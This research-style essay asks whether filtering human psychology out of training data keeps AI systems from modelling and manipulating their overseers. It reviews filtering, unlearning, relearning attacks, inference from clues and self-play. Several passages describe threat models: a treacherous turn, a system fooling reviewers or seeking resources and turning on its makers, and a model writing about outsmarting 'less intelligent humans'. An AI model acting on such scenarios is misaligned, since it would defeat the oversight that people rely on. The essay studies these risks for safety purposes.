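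The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their overall scores on multiple-choice tests of the subjects meant to be kept did not drop noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. Stricter filters made the models worse at predicting biology papers, and very strict ones made them worse at everything. On open-ended health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. One of these models attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Rathi and Radford had deliberately left psychology out of their definition of medicine, so the model had apparently still learned about teenagers.

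Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of the way through training to start filtering, it was roughly ten times less effective.

### Trying to teach the knowledge back

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used larger models and tried much harder to undo the filter's effects. They filtered out biology that could stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining collection. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those it judged harmless.

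The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They performed at chance on dangerous-biology questions when they could not see a list of possible answers. Withholding the list matters because someone can get 46% of the original multiple-choice test right by always picking the longest answer.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning the material, more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge.

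They point out that 10,000 steps is not very much for an attacker who already has the computers and expertise. They expect suitable text to be harder to get, since the dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. Someone who wants to teach a model about people would not have this problem, because any library or record of conversations would do.

Filtered models also regained the knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular paper, and filtered models did well when given the summary. Filtering had removed the facts but left the models able to use them when supplied. A model trained on nothing about people could presumably use a description of its overseer in the same way.

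*Circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden subjects, did stop models from using the summaries. It could be a useful addition to a filter, but no defence withstood further training combined with a helpful prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training text. It didn't reliably help, and it often improved the filtered models' scores on the real subject, perhaps because the models still learned the right concepts from the false text. Developers who replaced accurate psychology with nonsense about people might have the same problem.

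### Removing the knowledge later

Developers would find it more convenient to train one model on everything and delete its knowledge of people afterwards, which researchers call *unlearning*. So far unlearning has proved weaker than filtering, mainly because it tends to leave the original knowledge in the network. It usually changes the model's behaviour only superficially, and a little more training can undo the change.

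Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on medical text towards random noise. The unlearned model at first looked much more ignorant, with three times the error on medical text of the model trained with token removal. But it needed 13 times fewer tokens of medical text than that model to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model's test performance is therefore a poor guide to how long its ignorance will last.

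More recent work has not removed the weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recover forgotten content after training on harmless text that does not contain it. The method in *BLADE* (2026) ranked first of eight in one comparison of forgetting, but it also became less effective when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material. The technique in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes some progress by reducing how much a model relearns, even in comparisons between models that started out equally ignorant.

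Another approach is to let the model learn the forbidden subject, but only in a part of the network that developers can delete. Training calculates a gradient, which determines the direction in which each parameter changes. In *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, text from the forget domain changes only a reserved set of parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, describes a more direct version, which calculates all the gradients for this text as usual, then sets them to zero for every parameter outside the reserved set. When the model trains on text from the retain domain, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

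This could suit psychology, because one training run would produce a version of the model with the subject and a version without it. In principle it also copes better with missed labels, since the network can learn from a few labelled examples to sort similar text by itself. But the subject has to fit into a separate part of the network. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a test in which repeated passages could change only one group of neurons and all other text could change only another. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers deleted anything, apparently because it had no neurons that learned from both kinds of text. Deleting the neurons reserved for repeated passages made it worse still. Memorised passages should be easier to isolate than a whole subject. Understanding of people is likely to be even harder to isolate, because theory of mind in the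 models that Wu and colleagues studied depended heavily on machinery for ordinary reading.

*DETER* (2026) combines document filtering with suppressing what the model learns about the unwanted domain during pretraining. This made the domain substantially harder to teach back to the model than filtering alone did, with limited damage to other abilities. It also addresses a basic weakness of filters, which select documents by topic rather than by what a model will learn from them.

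### From medicine to minds

People can write down a boundary for medicine. Rathi and Radford count symptoms, drugs, physiology and disease as medicine, but not public health, childcare or psychology. A doctor might disagree with the list but could still apply it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. They doubt that it can prevent general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. If they are right, a filter could probably remove academic psychology, because details such as the results of conformity experiments and the names of cognitive biases appear in a limited number of documents that use distinctive words.

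Nearly every kind of text contains everyday knowledge of human psychology, including novels, court judgments, war histories and match reports. A programmer's comment may warn that impatient users will press a button twice. Even single words can convey this knowledge. For example, "pretended" implies an intention to mislead, and "unfortunately" implies that somebody wanted a different outcome. A list of forbidden words can filter out text about biological weapons because words like "pathogen" rarely appear in text on other subjects. A similar list for psychology would have to include "want", "think" and "know", and discarding every document with two such words would leave very little prose.

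Filtering single tokens removes only some of the psychological information in a text. In the sentence "She was afraid he would be angry, so she put the letter back before he came home," a filter could hide "afraid" and "angry", but the remaining words would still describe someone acting in secret. The filter would have to hide the whole sentence, and perhaps the next one, in which he notices that the envelope is open. A model might also infer the meaning of the missing words from the remaining text.

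Labeling this kind of content is at least possible. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) needed 6,000 short dialogues that neither stated nor implied any preference, desire or intention, and used a separate AI model to check each one. The dialogues were generated for this purpose, so there was little to remove. Applying the same standard to the web would probably discard most of what people write there.

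Developers could instead start with an approved collection of texts on subjects such as mathematics, physics and engineering, as in Hubinger's STEM AI. They would then have to filter out only the remarks about people that turn up in technical writing, such as "the reader may object" or a story about how a theorem got its name. This seems far more practical than cleaning the whole web, but the model would learn almost nothing outside the approved subjects.

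### How much would get through

Even an accurate filter could miss a large amount of text about human psychology. Suppose, to use invented figures, that developers have 10 trillion tokens of text, 20% of which carry information about what people believe, want or will do. A filter that catches 99% of those tokens removes 1.98 trillion and misses 20 billion, which is as much text as 150,000 novels, at three words to every four tokens. It is also more than half of what Rathi and Radford's largest model would have been trained on, by the usual rule of 20 training tokens for each parameter. If the filter caught only 90%, 200 billion tokens would remain.

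A model can learn a surprising amount from such leftovers. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages in 2019, it tried to remove all text that wasn't in English. Some English pages still contained a few words of French, such as a quoted joke. OpenAI found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025%, but GPT-2 had still learned basic French. In the invented example, the 20 billion tokens would make up about 0.25% of the remaining text, ten times the share of French in GPT-2's training data.

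The medical results are the best reason to think that a filter can work even if it misses some text. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with its own reference labels about 11% of the time, yet the models trained on its output learned almost no medicine. Developers can also set a poor classifier to flag anything remotely suspicious. It then removes nearly all of the forget domain and much of the retain domain, but a large enough model can learn the retain domain from the text that remains. However, when Rathi and Radford added random errors to their best labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Imperfect labels are therefore tolerable mainly when the filter errs by removing too much, which for psychology could mean removing most of the collection.

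Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give a reason to expect such a filter to hurt a model more as computing power grows. The evidence is indirect, because they studied filters that remove poor-quality text rather than a particular subject. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large web archive, and made five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on the filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample, after enough passes through it. Mohri and colleagues project that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, leaving the text unfiltered would beat the standard filters at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. With that much computing power, text becomes the scarce resource, so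 discarding a fifth of it is a loss even if much of the discarded text looks useless.

In other experiments, Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words shuffled to the training data. These documents harmed the smallest model but helped larger ones, given enough training. The researchers suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Similarly, fragments left by a psychology filter could put "insulted" near "angry".

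They also offer a simple mathematical picture of how a large, well-trained model makes predictions. It gives each possible continuation *y* of a text *x* the probability

P(*y* | *x*) = (total similarity to *x* of training examples that continue with *y*) / (total similarity to *x* of all training examples).

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 scenes in which someone is insulted, and the person gets angry in 900 of them. A filter that removes 99% of the scenes at random leaves ten, and in about nine of those the person gets angry. The model still predicts anger about 90% of the time, provided that the ten scenes outweigh the many others that are only faintly similar. This example overstates how much a model would learn from ten scenes, because real networks need repetition, and Rathi and Radford's small models clearly did worse with less of it. But it shows why a low count of leftover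 tokens is only limited reassurance. The filter would work better if the text it missed were uninformative, for example if it caught every scene about insults and missed only passing mentions of people's moods.

Even a 7,000-fold slowdown may leave a very large model with a lot of knowledge. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Dividing by 7,000 gives 7 × 10^22, which is still about 180 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest unfiltered model, and that model could already answer many health questions sensibly. The slowdown would have to exceed a million-fold to bring the largest current models down to that level. It might, since the slowdown grew with model size in every comparison Rathi and Radford made. But they tested nothing above 1.8 billion parameters, and they say the trend might reverse when models become capable enough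 to learn from the few examples the filter misses.

### An experiment on psychology itself

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no experiment that filtered out psychology, persuasion or social reasoning. In the closest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out discussion of AI systems, including fictional ones such as HAL 9000. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They asked models with 6.9 billion parameters what an AI assistant would do in various situations, such as when it could avoid being shut down. Filtering lowered the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to unfiltered text instead lowered it to 9%. These results concern how a model expects an AI to behave, and Tice and colleagues did not measure whether the models became worse at predicting people.

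A direct test would train several models of each size on different versions of the same collection:

- the full text;
- the text without academic psychology, self-help, marketing and advice on negotiation;
- the text without any passage that states or implies what someone believes, wants or feels;
- the full text minus a random selection as large as the strictest filter removes, to separate the loss of psychology from the loss of data.

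Each model would need to be good at mathematics, physics and programming for the result to matter. Tests of what it knows about people would have to be harder to pass by shortcuts than the usual ones, since *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that models can pass several popular theory-of-mind tests that way. Every story about a false belief should be paired with a similar story that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Psychologists already use one in which a camera photographs an object, someone moves the object, and the question is where it appears in the photograph. A model that fails both stories has trouble keeping track of events, while one that fails only the story about belief may be ignorant of minds.

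The researchers should also measure how quickly each model learns to predict which answers human reviewers will approve, because Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument depends on that ability. Finally, they should count how many tokens of ordinary conversation a filtered model needs, in its prompt or in further training, before it predicts people as well as an unfiltered one.

Tice and colleagues report using about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for each of their models, so four models of that size would take about 80,000. Smaller models would show the trend with much less compute. If the gap in predicting people widens with model size, remains after long exposure to conversation, and the filtering reduces scientific ability only slightly more than the random removal does, developers could reasonably try the method on a more capable system. If the filtered models catch up after reading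 a few hundred pages of dialogue, filtering will only delay their knowledge of people until they start talking to someone.

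## Could the system work out human psychology for itself?

If developers managed to remove every trace of human psychology from the training data, the system would start work ignorant of people. But the problems it is given, the feedback on its answers and the computer it runs on would all carry some information about the people who produced them.

### Clues in the work itself

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their own proposal faces this difficulty, because even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them, especially if the puzzles stand in for human problems. Suppose a hospital disguises its staff rota as a puzzle about placing numbered tokens in numbered slots. No token may fill two slots in a row, and each needs a gap of several slots after every five it fills. A system that solves thousands of these puzzles could learn that the tokens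 stand for things that tire and need rest, even if it has never seen the word "nurse".

Rewards carry information too. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" conveys at most one bit, and less if the system can predict it. If reviewers accept 95% of answers, each verdict conveys about 0.29 bits on average, so a million convey about 290,000. That is as much information as about 50,000 words of English, by Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter. Many of those bits concern the quality of the answers, but the rest show which bad answers get past the reviewers. With a mechanical proof checker, the verdicts depend only on the proofs, and the remaining clues to human psychology are in the choice of theorems.

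Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, has argued that the task matters more than the source of the feedback. In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, he guessed that feedback on each step of the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people as feedback on results alone, but give a marketing system only about 1% more. He made up the numbers, but the contrast is reasonable, because a marketing system has to learn about people to do its job.

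Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently capable AI could learn a great deal from its own code and circuits alone. Developers can strip out comments and variable names, but the design is harder to disguise. An image format with red, green and blue channels suits an eye with three kinds of colour receptor. A shutdown command suggests that the developers expect to need to stop the system. The system could learn something about its makers' bodies and worries from these clues, but very little about what would persuade them.

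Tools and conversation would probably reveal much more. A program that asks "Are you sure?" before deleting a file implies that its users make mistakes and regret them. A search engine would end the system's ignorance almost immediately. A user who types "No, the other one, I've told you twice" reveals what she thinks the system should remember, and how she reacts when it doesn't. The system could learn about people from such remarks, much as summaries in a prompt helped the filtered biology models. Developers could withhold these tools and accept questions only in a formal language, but they would then have to hold every user to the same rules.

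### What an unbroken vase reveals

A robot could learn something about its owner without meeting her. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have already arranged a room to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

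Their algorithm works this out by simulating the past. It assumes that Alice usually picks the better action when the difference matters to her, and picks almost at random when it doesn't. Her preferences are a list of weights, θ, on features of the room such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on a carpet. For any choice of weights, the algorithm calculates

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), summed over every possible past that ends in *s*₀,

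where *s*₀ is the room as the robot finds it. It then adjusts the weights to make that room as probable as it can, while favouring small weights. Finally, it combines the inferred preferences with Alice's instruction, and the robot walks around the vase to the door.

To see why a lived-in room is informative, suppose Alice chooses at random among equally short routes, half of which go through the vase. If she doesn't mind breaking it, the vase survives one crossing with probability 1/2 and ten crossings with probability 1/1,024. If she minds, it almost always survives. A robot that started with even odds and found the vase intact would put the odds that she minds at two to one after one crossing and about a thousand to one after ten.

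Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in several *gridworlds*, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, the robot found two apples in a basket near some trees and, without instructions, began to pick more. In another, it found a toy train running and one of two batteries gone, and inferred that it should put in the remaining battery when the train needed it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a 2020 paper, describes another example, in which a robot finds a pristine carpet beside a paved path and infers that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

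The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked straight through it. The algorithm did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because it then considered pasts in which she would have had to walk around the vase. In the first room, it wrongly inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets, because her likely routes happened to cross them. In the train room, it could not determine whether she wanted the train to run or disliked batteries.

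The researchers had also given the algorithm a lot of help by building in how the room worked, which features might matter, and the assumption that someone with preferences had been there. In this report's terms, it began with a simple human model and only filled in the details. A system with no such model would first have to come up with the idea of a person with preferences, such as Alice.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of this help. Their version learns its own features and works with simulated jointed robots. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, including the speed of each joint, it can work out how the cheetah got there and imitate it. It still needs a simulator and assumes that someone acted with a purpose. They also point out that a messy room is poor evidence of how clean its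 owner wants it, since he may have been too busy to tidy it.

### Is any description of the world free of people?

One critic of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay thought it was generally impossible to avoid modelling people at least implicitly, because almost any practical way of dividing up the world is already human. To follow a rule against side effects, for example, an AI has to treat some situations as the same. Two rooms that differ only in where the dust has settled count as the same, but a room with a broken vase counts as different, because people care about vases and not about dust. The critic thought quantum field theory might be an exception to his claim, but he wasn't certain.

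The reply was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as a system that manipulates its operators, not to remove all traces of people. A definition of "human-independent" that allows only the concepts of fundamental physics is the wrong one. The reply seems right about the aim. A system that treats a vase as one object has learned something about the scale at which people live, but this doesn't help it learn how to flatter them.

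The critic also raised a worry that is harder to answer. He suggested that if developers push hard to reduce the total amount of human modelling, their systems may do less of it, but in implicit ways that are difficult to understand. The system that solved the hospital's puzzles, for example, might represent the nurses only as tokens that wear out. An overseer who searched its internal workings for thoughts about people could easily miss them, and Garrabrant's case for the restriction depends on overseers being able to find such thoughts.

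### How much could it infer from a few clues?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the best-known case that very little evidence may be enough. In his story "That Alien Message" (2008), a civilisation of unusually clever people living in a simulation notices stars changing brightness in a pattern, and discovers that the pattern encodes pictures from outside their universe. The pictures arrive years apart, but the people work out much of the outsiders' physics after only a few. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

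Critics, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal in a 2023 reply, object that many theories fit so few pictures, and that scientists need experiments to choose between them. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, while a webcam picture is only a thousand or so pixels high. Three frames of the apple therefore fit both theories equally well. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of relativity, which is compatible with this objection, but a system has to find out which theory is true before it can use its knowledge.

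Bayes' rule separates what intelligence can contribute here from what it cannot:

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B).

A more intelligent system can think of better hypotheses and calculate these probabilities more accurately. But if A and B make the evidence equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however intelligent the system is. The vase far from Alice's route was an example. Similarly, patient engineers and vain ones could set identical physics problems, in which case the problems would not help the system work out which kind of engineer had set them.

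A very capable system could still narrow down the possibilities by thinking. Bostrom imagines one that works out which laws of physics are simple, what kinds of life and society might evolve under them, and how such societies would try to control an AI. It might conclude that its makers probably evolved, compete with one another and dislike being harmed. But these conclusions would hold for many possible species. To predict which argument will persuade a tired engineer, the system would need details that depend on accidents of human evolution and culture, and pure reasoning is unlikely to supply them.

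The critics' point about experiments also implies a danger, because a system that exchanges messages with people can choose its own evidence. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one possibility out of about a million, if each answer rules out half of those remaining. Even a system that only submits designs for approval could vary them and see which ones pass. Keeping a system ignorant may therefore depend more on ensuring that nobody reacts to what it does than on removing the last few clues from its surroundings.

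### Facts missing from the training text

Researchers have tested how well language models infer facts that their training data only implies. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between known cities and hidden ones, which were identified only by names like "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, and the researchers added some error to the distances.

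One of the hidden cities was Paris. When asked to name the cities, the trained models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between foods from the right country and from neighbouring ones, they put an average probability of 57% on the correct food.

In another task, models trained on the results of single coin flips had to infer how biased each coin was. According to Treutlein and colleagues, it takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. Using the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could tell which of these two coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

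This is a problem for filters, because a model can infer a fact that no single document contains. But the models had already learned where Paris was and what people eat there, and only had to connect this knowledge to a new label. A model trained without psychology would have no existing concept of resentment to connect to a label. Some of the other tasks required slightly more invention. Models learned to write down simple functions such as *x* + 883 from examples of their outputs, but they often failed when the examples came from a mixture of two functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

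Later experiments fit this pattern. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents. The models could not combine them in a single step, but could when they wrote out their reasoning, as current models routinely do. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a fondness for Wagner, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then answered as Hitler on other subjects too. It had inferred whom the details described, but once again this was someone covered in its earlier training.

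Models trained only on text from before a certain date allow a different test. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained a family of such models, called Ranke-4B, with cut-off dates from 1913 onwards. The earliest version cannot know about the First World War. It could not work out the date of a particular battle by reasoning, but it might be able to work out a scientific theory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model with a 1911 cut-off could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If one did, it would be good evidence that a model can reach important knowledge that nobody gave it. It would be weaker evidence about psychology, because text from before 1911 is full of people explaining one another's behaviour.

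### What chess engines learn about their opponents

Chess provides a cleaner test, because some engines have mastered it without seeing any games played by people. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. If a system could work out how people think just by mastering a game that people play, Leela should be good at predicting human moves.

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that it was not. They compared Leela with Stockfish, which searches through possible moves and at the time evaluated positions with rules written by human experts. They also compared it with Maia, a network of the same type as Leela that they trained on human games from the website Lichess. Maia predicts a player's next move without searching ahead for the best one. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*,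 repeated the comparison with a newer model that also takes both players' ratings into account. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each system predicted correctly. The results are for Stockfish at the deepest search setting tested, the strongest version of Leela, and a Maia model trained on mid-level players' games.

| Players | Stockfish | Leela | Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
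| Skilled | 36.86 | 39.97 | 50.79 | 51.72 |
| Advanced | 39.83 | 44.29 | 52.61 | 54.15 |
| Master | 44.61 | 47.75 | 50.76 | 53.87 |
| Average | 40.43 | 44.00 | 51.39 | 53.25 |

Leela's 44% is still far better than the roughly 3% expected from guessing at random among the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position. Even without training on human games, Leela predicts people's moves fairly well because people are trying to win, and a good move is often the obvious one. Training on human games helps most in predicting weaker players, with Maia-2 leading Leela by about 12 points for the weakest group and 6 for the strongest.

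Weakening a chess engine does not make it play more like a human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Stockfish limited to 15 different search depths and found that the stronger versions were generally better at predicting the moves of even weak players. Human mistakes evidently have their own patterns, which an engine can't discover just by playing badly. A system trying to fool its reviewers would need to know those patterns.

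More recent chess models can predict a wider range of human behaviour. Allie (2024), also trained on human games, predicts how long people think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) takes Maia as its baseline and reports a 25% improvement from modelling players' thinking explicitly. Both gains come from adding information about people, and neither is evidence that stronger self-play would have the same effect.

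The chess results also support the reply to the critic who thought every useful concept was human. Tang and colleagues cite research that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned without any human games. A system can evidently share a concept with people because both have studied the same game, so such an overlap does not mean that the system has learned about people.

But Leela is evidence only that a system can lack knowledge of people, not that it couldn't learn about them. Nobody trained it to predict people, and when the researchers trained the same type of network on human games, they got Maia, which does predict human moves. Chess is also unusual in that its rules contain almost no information about the people who play it, whereas an engineering system would work on problems that people have because of how they live.

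### A reason to study people

Knowing about people would not have helped Leela in training, because it only played against copies of itself. The same could be true of a system that earns its reward by proving theorems. In the 2021 discussion, Shah mostly accepted that such a system would be relatively safe if it were only somewhat more capable than people. To succeed at a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its makers, it would have to predict how they would respond, and it would know too little about them to do so.

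Shah was much more afraid of a far more capable system with the same design. If the system has goals, it will probably try to get more resources, since more computers would let it prove more theorems. People control the computers, so it would have a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. Shah thought that it might do this very quickly and then turn on its makers. A weaker system could have the same reason but lack the ability to act on it, so it would stay ignorant only until it became capable enough.

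Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on ignorance forever. He wanted a system that could do one important piece of scientific work, after which people would have better tools or more time to solve the rest of the problem. Shah did not object to postponing the problem this way. But the system would have to be capable enough to do the scientific work without being capable enough to learn about people on its own initiative. Neither claimed to know how far apart those two levels are.

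## How capable can a system become without learning from humans?

Garrabrant hoped a system could do one important piece of scientific work, but it would first have to learn how to do science. Current models learn much of this by predicting what people have written. Kumar and Garrabrant concede in *Thoughts on Human Models* that copying parts of human thinking may be the best way to get good performance. Those parts may also contain a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to remove.

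### Why human text is such a cheap teacher

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and at each step ten moves look plausible but only one works. A system that writes out whole proofs, and learns only whether each one is correct, has 10²⁰ candidates to try. At a billion a second, finding the correct proof would take about 1,600 years on average. If someone tells the system after each step whether that step was right, it needs at most 200 tries. If it reads the proof in a textbook, it doesn't have to search at all.

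Real searches are easier than this, because proofs share patterns that a system can learn from easier problems. But a written proof still saves a reader the search that somebody once had to do. The choices in a textbook proof amount to only about 66 bits (20 × log₂ 10). The web contains an enormous number of such results, usually without the failed attempts.

Hubinger discusses this cost as *training competitiveness*, meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training method without losing that lead. He expects imitation of human language to be competitive for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. The alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. This can be far more expensive in settings that are hard to simulate, because the system has to gather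 its own data and learns little from each attempt.

Shah took a similar view in his 2021 discussion with Garrabrant. He thought developers could train an AI to do good scientific reasoning without human teaching in some cases, but he would probably bet against it in general. Developers would have to run something like evolution to find good ways of reasoning, and learning from people seemed so much easier to him that it would usually be the best approach. Garrabrant answered that developers could start by building in what they know about good decision-making, which would reveal little about people. Shah agreed that every bit of good reasoning they specified would speed up the search, but said human feedback supplies far more bits. He thought a plan based on human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to work.

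### Judging answers and judging reasoning

As Shah and Garrabrant agreed, feedback on reasoning reveals more about people than feedback on results does, because machines can rarely judge reasoning. A computer can multiply two proposed factors to check whether they give the right number, but nobody has a similar test for whether a line of thought is promising. Even in a formal proof, a program can check that each step is valid, but not whether that step is useful.

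For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had labellers judge about 800,000 steps in a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI trained one checker on these labels and another only on whether the final answers were right, then had each checker choose among many attempted solutions. The checker trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for the other.

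In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek got much further with feedback on results. It trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct answers and for following a simple output format, and nobody graded its reasoning. The model's score on a US school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. This weakens one of Shah's reasons for doubt, because step-by-step human feedback was less necessary for good reasoning than he might have expected.

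But R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on trillions of tokens of text. A model that succeeds 15.6% of the time gets about 0.6 bits of information each time an attempt is marked right or wrong, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts gets about 0.00002 bits. Human text had made R1-Zero's starting model good enough to learn from its results, and a system without such text needs another way to reach that point.

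### Practice against an equal opponent

Self-play solves this problem for some games, because the opponent is always as good as the system. The system wins about half its games however badly it plays, so each result provides close to a full bit of information.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used this method in 2017, starting with random moves and learning Go from the rules, without any human games. Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây* reports that after about three days it won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had learned from human games. In those three days it played 4.9 million games, about 27 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day. Its successor, AlphaZero, took four hours to overtake the best chess program.

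DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. Like the chess results for Leela, this shows that a system can surpass people at a task even if it predicts their choices less accurately than a system trained on human examples.

AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because it had a perfect simulator. A short program worked out exactly what each move would do and who had won, at almost no cost. A later system, MuZero, planned its moves without being told the rules, but it still practised in a program that enforced them. According to Znews, MuZero could master board games that had no chance or hidden information. (Poker and Stratego, which have hidden information, needed other methods.)

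Even with a perfect simulator, a system may need human data to become highly capable. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, could practise in the game itself. But random play almost never produces a working army, so AlphaStar began by imitating hundreds of thousands of human games. When its developers removed the human data in tests, it played far worse.

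### Proteins and proofs

AlphaFold, Shah's example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The 2020 version learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and it compared each sequence with related ones from other organisms. Replacing that archive would cost about $17 billion, at the usual estimate of $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the predictions to DNA and drug-like molecules but still learned mainly from the same archive.

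These records are human data in the broad sense that people produced them, but they contain very little about human minds beyond hints about which proteins people find worth studying. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that developers can use people's measurements without teaching a system psychology. But it answers only one kind of question, about proteins that people choose, so it is poor evidence about general scientific reasoning.

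AlphaProof comes closer to reasoning. Together with another DeepMind system, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid steps. DeepMind trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proofs that passed the checker.

The checker replaced human judges, but AlphaProof still got its starting skill and its exercises from human text. DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on human proofs in Lean. It practised on some 80 million formal statements, which another language model had produced from about a million problems written by people.

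Since then, the leading mathematical systems have relied on human text at least as much. In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard while reasoning in ordinary English. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have used the company's language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with prime numbers. El Español's *La Superinteligencia se acerca y este experto en IA avisa* (2026) treats the proof as unconfirmed, and points out that even a correct one would not show that Claude can do independent research in any field. Because Claude learned from an immense amount of human writing, a correct proof would also be no evidence that a system could get this far without it.

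### What "zero data" means

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a language model that writes small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. For each puzzle it writes, the model receives a reward of 1 minus its average success rate on that puzzle, or nothing if it always fails or always succeeds. This pushes it towards puzzles that are hard but possible. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way gained about ten percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests, without any exercises from people.

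The "zero" refers only to this stage. The model had already learned from a vast collection of human text and code, and that occasionally affected the output. During training on the puzzles, another of the models wrote that the aim was to outsmart various intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The puzzles didn't mention people, so the idea presumably came from the earlier human text.

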